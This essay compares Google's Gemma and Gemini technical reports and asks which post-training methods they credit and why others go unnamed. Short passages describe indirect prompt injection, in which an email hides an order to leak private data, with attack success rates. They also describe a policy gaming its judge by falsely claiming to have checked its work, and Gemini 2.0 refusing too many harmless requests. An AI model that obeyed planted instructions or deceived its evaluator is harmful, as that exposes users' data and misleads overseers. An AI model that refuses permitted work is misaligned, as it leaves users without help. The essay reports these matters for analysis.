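The larger Gemma 3n model scored close to Gemma 3 4B on several tests, including 75.0 against 71.3 on HumanEval and 63.6 against 63.2 on MBPP. Google may have reused the Gemma 3 recipe, but many different recipes could give similar scores. Google has not mentioned BOND, WARM, WARP or the verifiable rewards in anything it has published about the model.

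### Gemma 4's reference back

In the July 2026 Gemma 4 report, the Gemma Team writes that it used "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team kept the Gemma 3 report's paragraph on data filtering word for word but dropped the ones on techniques and rewards. The post-training section no longer mentions reinforcement learning, reward models or distillation.

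The Gemma 4 report does not mention BOND, WARM or WARP in its text or reference list. The list also omits the paper by Agarwal and colleagues and the three outside papers on verifiable rewards. It includes DeepSeek only for a newer model, and Lambert only as a co-author of an instruction-following test.

The word "similar" is still useful evidence because it refers to a recipe that the team had described. Thirteen of the 20 BOND authors, including Sessa and Ramé, are core contributors to Gemma 4. The team therefore probably (about 85%) used some version of at least one of the three methods. The case for any particular method is weaker, because sixteen months separate the two reports and training a model to reason at length could well have required a different algorithm.

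On the same leaderboard, now called Arena, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 on 19 June 2026 and Gemma 3 27B scored 1366. That 85-point lead implies a win rate of about 62%. Gemma 3 27B had scored 1338 in March 2025, so the scale had shifted, and comparing 1451 with 1338 would exaggerate the improvement. Some competing models have "Thinking" in their names, but the Gemma 4 entries do not, and the team does not say which mode the raters saw.

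The benchmark gains are larger:

| Test | What it tests | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition maths | 20.8 | 89.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 29.1 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 84.3 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 67.6 | 85.2 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions | 90.4 | 98.9 |

Gemma 4 used its thinking mode on these tests, which Gemma 3 lacks. The smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, scored higher than Gemma 3 27B on AIME (37.5 to 20.8) but lower on MMLU Pro (60.0 to 67.6). This suggests that thinking helps much more with maths than with knowledge. Thinking can't explain every gain, because the score on RULER, a test of long inputs that the team ran without thinking, rose from 66.0 to 96.4 at 128,000 tokens. The team does not report any of these tests both with and without thinking, so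 it is unknown how much the mode contributed.

### Training the thinking mode

The Gemma Team cites only one paper for the thinking mode, OpenAI's system card for o1, an early reasoning model. System cards deal mainly with a model's abilities and safety, so this citation credits the idea of a thinking mode but leaves the training method uncredited.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes three ways to train such a mode. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained the final R1 model on thousands of written examples of reasoning. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models. Gemma 3 already had a large teacher, so distillation is a natural guess for Gemma 4, especially for its smallest models. The Gemma team does not say whether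 a teacher supplied the reasoning.

The Gemma Team also does not disclose what it rewarded. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness scored only the final part of a response, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while its safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language and accepted slightly lower test scores as a result. The Gemma Team must have made similar choices, and it also had to handle a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. It explains how to format the switch but not how it trained one model to work in both modes.

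## Gemini 2.5 and later Gemini models

The Gemma Team could leave its methods out of the Gemma 4 report because it had described them for Gemma 3. The Gemini Team has not published a comparable description for Google's main models. Its report on Gemini 1.0 describes the stages of post-training, but neither that report nor *Gemini 2.5* names a reinforcement learning algorithm. An early copy of *Gemini 2.5* is dated 17 June 2025, and the preprint followed in July. The report does not separately describe how Google post-trained the Gemini 2.0 models.

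### Seven sentences on post-training

The section on post-training has seven sentences and cites no papers. In order, the Gemini Team makes these claims:

| Claim | Left open |
|---|---|
| Better data for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning | What data, and how much |
| Gemini itself helps with quality control | Whether it filtered, corrected or wrote examples |
| More computing power for reinforcement learning | The amount, even relative to Gemini 1.5 |
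| A focus on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards" | The tasks, the judge and the weight of each reward |
| "Algorithmic changes" that keep longer training stable | The algorithm, before or after the changes |
| More varied and complex environments, with multi-step actions and tool use | Which environments |
| All this contributed to a gain of more than 110 points on the LMArena leaderboard | The share due to each change |

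Using more compute makes stability more important, because a longer run gives the policy more time to drift from its starting point and exploit errors in the reward model. WARM's averaged reward model and the moving anchors in WARP and J-BOND address this problem. A different KL penalty or an unpublished method could too, so the phrase "algorithmic changes" could refer to any of these.

An environment here is a setting in which the model acts and receives the results. For example, it might call a search engine, read the results and search again. If the reward arrives only at the end, the training algorithm has to determine which of the many steps contributed to it. The Gemini Team doesn't explain how it handled this.

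The section on thinking adds little. The Gemini Team writes that it used reinforcement learning to train its thinking models to use more computation before answering, up to tens of thousands of forward passes (about one per token written). The model controls how long it thinks, and users can set a limit. The section cites papers only for benchmarks. Google launched its first thinking model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek published its R1 paper, so it can't have taken its original method from that paper.

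### What a generative reward is

An ordinary reward model reads a response and its final layer produces a number. A generative reward model is a language model that judges the response in words, which the system then converts into a number. There are several ways to do this:

- **Probability of a verdict.** The system asks the judge whether the response is correct and uses P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) as the reward.
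- **Share of favourable verdicts.** The judge writes several evaluations, each with its own reasoning, and the reward is the fraction that approve.
- **Rubric.** The judge grades the response on a list of criteria, and the system adds up the points.

A judge that reasons before its verdict can redo a calculation and find the wrong step, while a model that outputs only a score has to detect the error in a single reading. The reasoning takes more compute. If a judge approves a response in 75% of its evaluations, a single verdict of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging eight independent verdicts reduces that to 0.15, but at 300 tokens each, the judge has to write 2,400 tokens, which may be longer than the response it is judging.

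Generative rewards suit tasks that a program can't check, such as explaining a legal dispute clearly. They can also help with verifiable tasks, such as when the judge model has to match "one half" to a reference answer of 0.5. But the policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, it might learn to claim that it has checked every step if that makes the judge miss more errors. A judge from the same model family as the policy may also make the same mistakes.

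Several published techniques fit the Gemini Team's phrase, though linking any of them to it is an inference. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, is the closest in wording, since its subtitle describes reward modelling as next-token prediction. Google had earlier used a simple version in the ranking model for SLiC-HF and RSO, which output its choice as text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also uses a language model's judgements, guided by written principles, as training feedback.

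### The Data Reward Model and the Critic

The best clue to what Google meant is in the safety section of *Gemini 2.5*. There the Gemini Team describes "Reinforcement Learning from Human and Critic Feedback", or RL*F, which combines two sources of reward:

1. **The Data Reward Model.** The team collects prompts from conversations between people and models, or between two models, and generates a representative sample of responses. People judge these, often by comparing several candidates. The reward model learns from their judgements and can then score new responses without asking them again.
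2. **The Critic.** A language model follows a prompt that tells it to grade responses against a fixed rubric. It needs no new human data, and the team can revise the rubric without running the training again.

The Critic is probably (about 85%) one of the "model-based generative rewards", since a prompted language model normally gives its grades as text. It is less clear whether the team used the same kind of Critic to train reasoning and coding, because the description appears under safety. However, the team used RL*F to make the model more helpful as well as to prevent harmful answers.

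The team cites no paper for the Data Reward Model, the Critic or the algorithm that trains the policy on their rewards. It doesn't say how it weighted the two rewards, or whether the Data Reward Model was an average of several models, as in WARM.

The safety results show why a rubric that is easy to change might be useful. According to the Gemini Team, the 2.0 models were much safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests, so for 2.5 it concentrated on reducing those refusals. The table gives changes from the corresponding Gemini 1.5 model, as measured by automated tests:

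| Measure | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

The 2.5 models kept only part of the reduction in violations but became more helpful. The team reviewed the flagged violations by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. In another automated test, Gemini models acted as attackers and tried to provoke bad responses. They found helpfulness failures in 8.1% of cases for 2.0 Flash, compared with 9.5% for 1.5 Flash. 2.0 Flash was less helpful than 1.5 Flash in the first test, and this conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on either result.

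### Two training methods with sources

The safety section credits papers for two training methods, the first of which is Constitutional AI. When the Gemini Team found unsafe answers or needless refusals, it produced better examples for supervised fine-tuning with recipes "loosely inspired by" the Constitutional AI paper, and people also revised responses. The wording does not specify how much of the original method the team used.

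Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. In the test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains a hidden order to send private information to the attacker. Google attributes Gemini 2.5's greater resistance to adversarial training, or training on such attacks, and cites its own white paper (Shi et al., 2025) for details.

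The results varied by model and type of attack. An attack that searches for effective strings of random tokens succeeded 67.2% of the time against 2.0 Flash and 4.2% against 2.5 Flash, but 63.8% against 2.5 Pro. Attacks written as natural-language scenarios, such as role-play, succeeded less often against 2.5 Pro (30.8%) than against 2.5 Flash (53.6%). Google evidently publishes and credits some training methods for its main models, at least in security.

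### Distillation and hardware faults

The report is also more specific about distillation, which it covers under architecture. The Gemini Team used distillation for models of Flash size and below. The report cites two papers on the method, from 2015 and 2018, and explains how the team saved storage space.

For every token of training text, a teacher model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary had 200,000 tokens, storing all the probabilities would take 200,000 numbers per position. The team instead used a *k*-sparse approximation, which keeps probabilities for only k tokens. If k were 100, each position would need 100 probabilities and the 100 tokens they belong to, a thousandth as many numbers. This still takes about k times as much storage as the text alone, but the team judged the improvement in its smaller models worth the extra storage. The team doesn't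 give k or explain how it chose which tokens to keep.

Storing predictions in advance works only if the text already exists, so the passage almost certainly describes distillation on fixed text, as in Gemma 2's pre-training. Google may have used on-policy distillation in post-training, but the passage is no evidence of it.

Google trained the models on several groups of 8,960 of its TPU chips, and at that scale hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The system could continue with fewer chips after a failure, which cut the delay from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. Chips also sometimes produced wrong results without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. The system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared results from each chip to find the faulty one. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats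 confirmed corruption, or about 15 steps in every 100,000.

Engineers outside Google could learn from both passages. The only numbers in the post-training section are the gains on LMArena, which aren't comparable to these figures.

### Missing from the reference list

The reference list contains none of the papers on BOND, WARM, WARP or on-policy distillation, and none of the outside papers that the Gemma Team cited for verifiable rewards. It also omits two Google DeepMind papers, *Generative Verifiers* and *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). The second would have been a natural citation for a model that reasons before answering. DeepSeek's R1 appears only as a competitor in the benchmark results.

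| Part of training | Evidence in *Gemini 2.5* |
|---|---|
| Distillation on fixed text | Credited |
| Adversarial training against prompt injection | Credited |
| Constitutional AI | Credited, as loose inspiration |
| Verifiable and generative rewards | Uncredited description |
| Data Reward Model and Critic | Uncredited description |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Not described, apart from a mention of unspecified changes |
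| BOND, WARM, WARP, on-policy distillation | Absent |

The Gemma Team had already credited BOND, WARM and WARP in March 2025, so timing doesn't explain the omissions. The contributors to Gemini 2.5 include Pier Giuseppe Sessa, Alexandre Ramé and Rishabh Agarwal, who were first authors on the papers about BOND, WARM and on-policy distillation, respectively. Similar overlaps were useful evidence for Gemma because the core teams were small. The Gemini list has well over a thousand names, so the presence of these three researchers is only weak evidence of which methods the team used.

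There is perhaps a 60% chance that Gemini 2.5 used a version of at least one of the three reward and policy methods, since Google had already used them in another product. But a method that worked for a 27-billion-parameter model trained partly by distillation from a larger model might not have suited Gemini 2.5 Pro, and long training with verifiable rewards may have required something else.

### A gain credited to everything

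Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and 2.5 Flash scored 111 points higher than 1.5 Flash. Those leads imply that the newer models would win about 67% and 65% of direct comparisons. The Gemini Team attributes the gains to a combination of better data, more computing power, algorithmic changes and new capabilities. It also reports a considerable improvement "straight out of pre-training", so post-training doesn't account for all of the gains.

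The benchmark scores give some idea of where the later changes mattered. Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the version tested, answers without thinking, while 2.5 Flash thinks first:

| Test | What it tests | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 29.7% | 72.0% |
| HiddenMath-Hard | Maths, with private questions | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.1% | 59.3% |
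| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 65.2% | 82.8% |
| FACTS Grounding | Staying faithful to a document | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 29.9% | 26.9% |

As with Gemma 3, the largest gains are in maths and programming, which fits training with verifiable rewards. Recall of facts got slightly worse. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain all the improvement, given the 22-point gain on HiddenMath-Hard. However, the two models also differ in pre-training data and architecture, which could explain some of it. The team also shows that accuracy rises when a model thinks for longer, but that experiment changes how the finished model is used, not how Google trained it.

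The team also reports results for a form of best-of-N sampling, in which the system chooses among several candidate answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 59.6% with one attempt per problem and 67.2% with this sampling. For 2.5 Flash, the scores were 48.9% and 60.3%. The team also introduces Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini develops several hypotheses in parallel and critiques them before answering. The team doesn't say which model chooses among candidates or how it learned to choose.

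### Model cards since Gemini 3

Google stated in the model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (April 2025) that it would release one detailed technical report per model family. It released one for Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3 and 4, it has published model cards but apparently no technical reports.

The links in the cards fit this reading. The architecture citations in the April 2025 card link to the Gemini 1.5 report, since the 2.5 report did not yet exist. The citations in the November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro card link to the reference list of the Gemini 2.5 report.

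A new technical report might not explain how the models were trained. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google describes technical reports as similar to academic papers and lists their subjects as capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance, with no mention of training methods.

Google DeepMind writes that the Gemini 3 Pro card has more essential information than earlier cards, especially on training data, distribution and intended uses. The company describes the model as new and not a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. On post-training, the card has three relevant statements:

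- The data included instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data.
- Google trained the model with reinforcement learning techniques that can use "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data".
- Safety measures included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback.

The statement about reasoning data closely resembles the one in the Deep Think card from three months earlier, except that Google no longer calls the techniques "novel". Google may have developed them for Deep Think and then used them for its main model, or it may just have reused the wording. The card doesn't explain what the critic in "human and critic feedback" is, so readers need the Gemini 2.5 report to understand the phrase.

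The card also lists user data among the training sources, including people's interactions with the model, subject to Google's privacy policy and users' settings. Google DeepMind does not say whether it used these interactions in post-training, where they could supply realistic prompts or show which answers people liked.

Google DeepMind's later model cards often refer readers to earlier ones. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describe their models as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refer readers to that model's card for the training dataset. *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the August 2026 card, mentions "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation" but does not identify them, and it refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for data processing.

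Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assesses whether the model could cause severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google (2026) also summarizes Gemini's training data in a document apparently prepared for the European Union's AI Act. The summary lists the same three types of post-training data as the Gemini 3 Pro card, in almost the same words.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. Google DeepMind's index of model cards lists the model, with an update dated 13 October. The index has 19 cards for Gemini models from Gemini 3 Pro onwards, including versions for images and audio.

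## How much of the published research the reports credit, and why

The Gemini 2.5 report names none of Google's published reinforcement learning methods. The Gemma 3 report names BOND, WARM and WARP, but leaves out many others that Google researchers had published by then. Counting how many papers from a fixed list the reports credit gives a rough measure of how much of this research they acknowledge.

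### Twelve methods and five reports

The list has 12 papers from 2023 and 2024, all mainly from Google, and each proposes a way to train a language model after pre-training. Four describe methods that at least one Gemma report credits: on-policy distillation, WARM, WARP and BOND. The other eight are the papers on SLiC-HF, RSO, ReST, IPO, Nash learning and ReST-EM; *Generative Verifiers*; and the paper by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues on training a model to correct its own answers. The sample is hand-picked and not exhaustive, and it has no papers from 2025.

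The reports are the four on Gemma and *Gemini 2.5*. The count leaves out the Gemini 1.5 report, and also the Gemini 1.0 report, which names no reinforcement learning algorithm and would not change the number of methods credited. A dash means the paper came out after the report.

| Method | Gemma 1 and 1.1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Absent | Credited | Credited | Absent | Absent |
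| WARM | Absent | Absent | Credited | Absent | Absent |
| WARP | – | Credited | Credited | Absent | Absent |
| BOND | Described | Described | Credited | Absent | Absent |
| Generative Verifiers | – | – | Absent | Described | Absent |
| Self-correction | – | – | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SLiC-HF, RSO, ReST, ReST-EM, IPO and Nash learning (each) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The reports credit four of the 12 methods at least once. Of the 55 table cells without a dash, six are credits, three are uncredited descriptions and 46 are absences. No report cites any of the 12 papers for anything other than training.

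Two of the grades are generous. *Generative Verifiers* counts as described because the Gemini Team mentions generative rewards, although several other techniques fit that phrase. BOND counts as described for Gemma 1.1 only because Sessa and colleagues later identified the "novel" algorithm as BOND. The grade "absent" is strict, because it doesn't reflect the Gemma Team's statement that Gemma 4's post-training was similar to Gemma 3's.

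### How the rule changes the count

| Rule | Methods credited |
|---|---|
| Main rule | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Accept uncredited descriptions as well | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Add WIND, mostly a university project, and the study of reward ensembles by Eisenstein and colleagues | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Leave out distillation, which learns from a teacher and not from preferences or rewards | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Count only credits in *Gemini 2.5* | 0 of 12 |
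| Count only credits with enough detail to repeat the training | 0 of 12 |

The choice of papers affects the result more than these variations suggest. The four credited methods are on the list because the Gemma reports credit them, and the other eight are uncredited. Google researchers published far more than 12 papers on post-training in these years, so the credited share of all those papers must be well below a third.

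But a team could not have used all 12 methods at once. SLiC-HF, RSO, ReST, ReST-EM, IPO, Nash learning and BOND all train the policy on preferences or rewards, and a team would normally pick one of them for a given stage. A recipe with one method each for distillation, reward modelling, policy training and merging would use four from the list. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* credits four, which is about as many as anyone could expect. It is harder to explain why the Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4 reports credit none.

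### Commercial secrecy

If Google withholds methods to keep them from competitors, it should be most guarded about its commercial models. It should also withhold other useful details about them, not only the names of post-training methods. The three latest reports fit this prediction well. The figures for Gemma are for the largest model in each generation:

| Detail | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Gemini 2.5 (July 2025) | Gemma 4 (July 2026) |
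|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | Not given | 31 billion |
| Training data | 14 trillion tokens | Not given | Not given |
| Chips | 6,144 | Groups of 8,960, number of groups not given | 10,240 |
| Teacher probabilities kept per token | 256 | "k", no value | Not mentioned |
| Methods credited, of the 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row is the most informative. Both teams distilled smaller models from larger ones during pre-training and kept only some of the teacher's probabilities, but only the Gemma Team reports how many it kept. A three-digit number would have taken little space in the Gemini report, and Google had already published one for Gemma four months earlier.

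The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* moves closer to Gemini's practice. The Gemma Team gave a token count for Gemma 3, but the Gemma 4 report instead describes "a large-scale, diverse collection of data", in a sentence that closely matches one in *Gemini 2.5*. The reference back to Gemma 3 can explain why the report omits post-training methods, but not why it omits the token count, because the Gemma 3 report could not have included the amount of data used for a later model.

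Google has given a commercial reason for withholding other information about Gemini. In late 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published the *Google Transparency Report*, which contains the company's answers to a questionnaire about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google declines to reveal how much computation it used because the figure could "give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and it calls the model's cost highly confidential for a similar reason. Neither answer is about training algorithms, but Google probably withholds details of those to protect them from competitors too.

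Competitors can't learn from the published papers on BOND, WARM and WARP which methods passed Google's internal trials. A laboratory choosing among dozens of published methods would save a great deal of computing power if it knew which few Google had kept for its best model.

Google's secrecy is probably (about 80%) the main reason that the Gemini 2.5 report credits none of the 12 methods. Secrecy doesn't easily explain why the Gemma Team named its methods in March 2025, when Google already had strong competitors. Google also describes how it trained Gemini to resist prompt injection and how it handles faulty chips, so it keeps only some of its methods secret.

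### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), the newspaper described a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive. The rules particularly affected work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

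DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This reply confirms a policy change but not its details.

Nolan, writing in August 2026, mentions no later change to the rules. She reports that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory that month and its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. It is too early to tell whether this will affect what the company publishes.

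A six-month embargo alone cannot explain the gaps in the table, because BOND had been public for a year when the Gemini 2.5 report came out and for two years when the Gemma 4 report did. The embargo could still hide newer work. For example, the Gemma Team used "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP for Gemma 3, and a paper on those improvements would be an obvious candidate for delay.

The same caution may also have affected the technical reports, since naming the methods used in a product reveals commercially valuable techniques. The timing fits loosely, because the last report to name methods appeared in March 2025, just before the news story. But DeepMind must have introduced the rules before the newspaper heard of them, and if they already applied in March, they didn't stop the Gemma Team from naming methods.

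Google may have lost some researchers because it restricted publication. Nolan cites figures from Zeki Data, which tracks the movement of technical staff, showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the new rules. But the current and former employees Nolan interviewed also blamed higher pay elsewhere, shares in competitors that had not yet gone public, low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. The rules are therefore at most one cause among several.

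### The authors trained the models

Teams tend to use methods that their own members invented, and the credits in Google's reports fit this pattern. Most of the people who wrote the WARM, WARP and BOND papers also worked on Gemma. They knew the methods' undocumented details and had working code.

But some of the researchers who developed the uncredited methods also work on Gemma. Olivier Bachem, Sertan Girgin and Nikola Momchev, who co-wrote the paper on Nash learning, are core contributors to Gemma 4. The longer list of contributors in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes Tianqi Liu, first author on the RSO paper, and Arian Hosseini, second author on *Generative Verifiers*.

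Bachem, Girgin and Momchev also co-wrote BOND, so they had a stake in both methods, but the Gemma reports credit only BOND. This suggests that the team had some reason other than authorship to prefer it, such as better results or lower compute requirements.

The Gemma Team also credits outsiders, and it cited only their papers for the code and maths rewards in Gemma 3. Authorship therefore seems to have strongly influenced which methods the team used, without being a requirement.

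It is a much weaker explanation for why a report names no methods at all. Sessa and Ramé contributed to both Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4, but neither report mentions their methods.

### Small models and large ones

Perhaps Gemini needs different methods because it is much larger than Gemma. This is certainly true of distillation, since the largest model in a company's range has no larger model to learn from. All the Gemma 3 models learned from a larger teacher, but in the Gemini 2.5 series only the models of Flash size and below did.

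WARP may also suit small models better. Its repeated rounds require several times as much reinforcement learning as an ordinary run, and that extra training is easier to accept for a model of 7 billion parameters than for one many times larger.

Model size gives the Gemini Team no clear reason to avoid WARM or J-BOND. Large reward models favor WARM because it saves more with them, and nothing in J-BOND's design limits it to small models.

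Model size also cannot explain why the team names no substitutes. If the Gemini Team had rejected BOND in favour of something better suited to a large model, it could have named the replacement. We would then expect the post-training section to credit different research, but it credits none.

### Space and genre

Authors may cut the training recipe to fit architecture, safety and dozens of benchmarks into one report, but naming a method takes few words. The Gemma Team credits distillation, BOND, WARM and WARP in one sentence of 31 words, not counting the citations.

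The Gemini Team also had room for citations in other sections of *Gemini 2.5*. The architecture section cites eight papers for mixture-of-experts layers and nine for the claim that large models can be unstable in training. The coding section cites the papers behind its benchmarks but gives no source for the "novel training techniques" that the team says it developed.

The Gemma 4 report has the same imbalance. The Gemma Team names and cites a method for encoding the position of words, two for saving memory, and one for generating text faster. One of those papers dates from 2026, so the team was still following and crediting recent research. But anyone who downloads Gemma 4 can inspect its architecture, whereas the post-training recipe, which the team leaves out, can't be inspected that way. This choice of what to disclose is consistent with the team having something to hide.

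The conventions of technical reports probably matter to some extent, because thin accounts of post-training are common beyond Google. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Rufus-Air*, a paper from Amazon, that such accounts often read "more like a system card than like a reproducible recipe". New teams copy the format of earlier reports, and a short section with no citations no longer looks odd. That habit could keep reports vague even where nobody has decided to hide anything. But the habit is hard to separate from secrecy, because the companies that set the format were already competing with one another.

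### Methods that failed at scale

Google's researchers may have tried some of the 12 methods on large models and found they didn't help. The published results make this plausible for some uncredited methods. For example, RSO's lead over DPO on summaries shrank with a larger policy, and ReST did poorly on chat.

This explanation works less well for SLiC-HF, which was competitive with a much larger PPO model. It fails for BOND, WARM and WARP, because the Gemma Team used improved versions of all three on models of up to 27 billion parameters, so they evidently worked at that size. They might still have failed on Gemini, but the team reports no such trial.

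Nobody outside Google can check how often this happened. Companies seldom publish failed trials, so outsiders can't distinguish a method that failed in a large test from one that the team never tried or chose not to disclose.

The eight uncredited methods probably went uncredited more because the teams had better or more familiar alternatives than because of secrecy. If the Gemma Team had used IPO, for example, it would have had little reason to hide it while naming BOND in the same paragraph.

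### Developers who publish the recipe

Some developers disclose much more. Ai2 released the data and code for Tülu 3. With Olmo 3 (2025), it also released pre-training data and checkpoints from several stages of training, so outsiders can study how the model develops.

Amazon's *Rufus-Air* is a more recent example. Chang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, in eight stages. For supervised fine-tuning, they used about nine million examples, all from 17 public datasets that they list. They then trained the model on reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use and, last, human-style preferences.

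| | Gemini 2.5 | Gemma 3 | Tülu 3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names its reinforcement learning methods | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the order of stages | In outline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the post-training data | By type | By type | Yes | Yes |
| Gives scores for separate stages | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The order of the training stages matters. Chang and colleagues put the stages with checkable rewards early and the preference stage last, which limits the time the policy has to exploit a judge's mistakes. Gemma 3's training also used both kinds of reward, but anyone trying to repeat it would have to guess the order.

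The scores for each stage let readers see where an ability came from. On one test of creative writing, judged by a language model, Rufus-Air won 38.6% of comparisons before the preference stage and 53.0% after it. The official chat version of the same base model scored 60.3%. Rufus-Air's weakness in creative writing therefore appeared before the preference stage, which repaired much of it. Reasoning training raised the score on a science test from 68.2 to 73.5 and lowered the score on a maths competition from 90.8 to 88.0. (The second change could easily be noise, as the competition has only 30 problems.)

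Some of the paper's conclusions come from training experience rather than controlled experiments, and the paper marks which ones. It also describes the recipe as small enough for teams outside the leading laboratories, but supervised fine-tuning alone used 512 high-end chips, which few university groups have.

Neither project is closely comparable to Gemini. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute, and Amazon built Rufus-Air from another company's model and public data. Both projects show that a full account is possible, but Ai2 and Amazon had much less to lose by publishing one than Google would with its main product.

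### Outside ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition found is from December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score fell from 58 to about 41. They had changed the indicators and made several stricter, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. Google lost six points and finished in the middle of the 13 companies. (Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

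Only three of the index's 100 indicators cover post-training methods: whether a company discloses its training stages, the purpose of each stage, and the training code. Google got the points for stages and purposes but not for code.

Google earned the point for stages by listing data filtering with "conditional pre-training", supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF in the *Google Transparency Report*. The list leaves out verifiable rewards, which the Gemini Team describes in its own report as a focus of its post-training. A company can therefore get full marks on stages and purposes without naming an algorithm or every important kind of reward.

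Total scores are also a poor guide to how well a company documents its training methods. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32, although the company's R1 paper explains its reinforcement learning in more detail than any Gemma report does. DeepSeek lost points elsewhere, because the index also covers data, computing power, the use of finished models and their effects on society. Developers that release open weights scored higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the lower half.

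For Google, the index is more useful as evidence of general secrecy. The company scored zero on the indicators for basic model information, which include the model's size, architecture and any teacher model it learned from. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Google released the Gemini 2.5 model card and technical report late. British lawmakers then questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments to release them.

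### What outsiders lose

The most practical loss is that outsiders can't trace a behaviour to the training step that caused it. The Gemini 2.0 models, for example, refused too many harmless requests. The cause could have been the examples in supervised fine-tuning, the reward model, the Critic's rubric, or the weight the team gave to safety, and each would need a different fix. Google could compare versions of the model trained with and without each part, but outsiders can only measure how often the finished model refuses.

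Outsiders also can't tell whether a known weakness affects a product. For example, they don't know whether J-BOND's trouble with right-or-wrong rewards on hard problems carried over to Gemma 3. If researchers knew, they could decide whether to work on that weakness.

Other developers lose time as well. Chang and colleagues write that companies disclose least about the details a team needs most, including engineering choices that can make reinforcement learning succeed or fail. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI company, warned in The Next Web that DeepMind's new rules would hold back innovation. Her company gains from other people's open research, but so do universities and most small developers.

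Wan and colleagues argue more broadly that the public needs information about AI companies to govern them, reduce harm and keep markets competitive. That argument is stronger for data, safety tests and the effects of finished models than for the name of an algorithm. A regulator would learn little from hearing that Google used BOND unless it also knew which rewards the model was trained to pursue.

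### The case for limited disclosure

Finding out which methods work takes many expensive experiments. If competitors could copy the results immediately, a company would have less reason to pay for the experiments or to let its researchers publish methods. Readers of the BOND paper may be better off with a published method, even if Google keeps its recipe private, than if neither the method nor the recipe existed.

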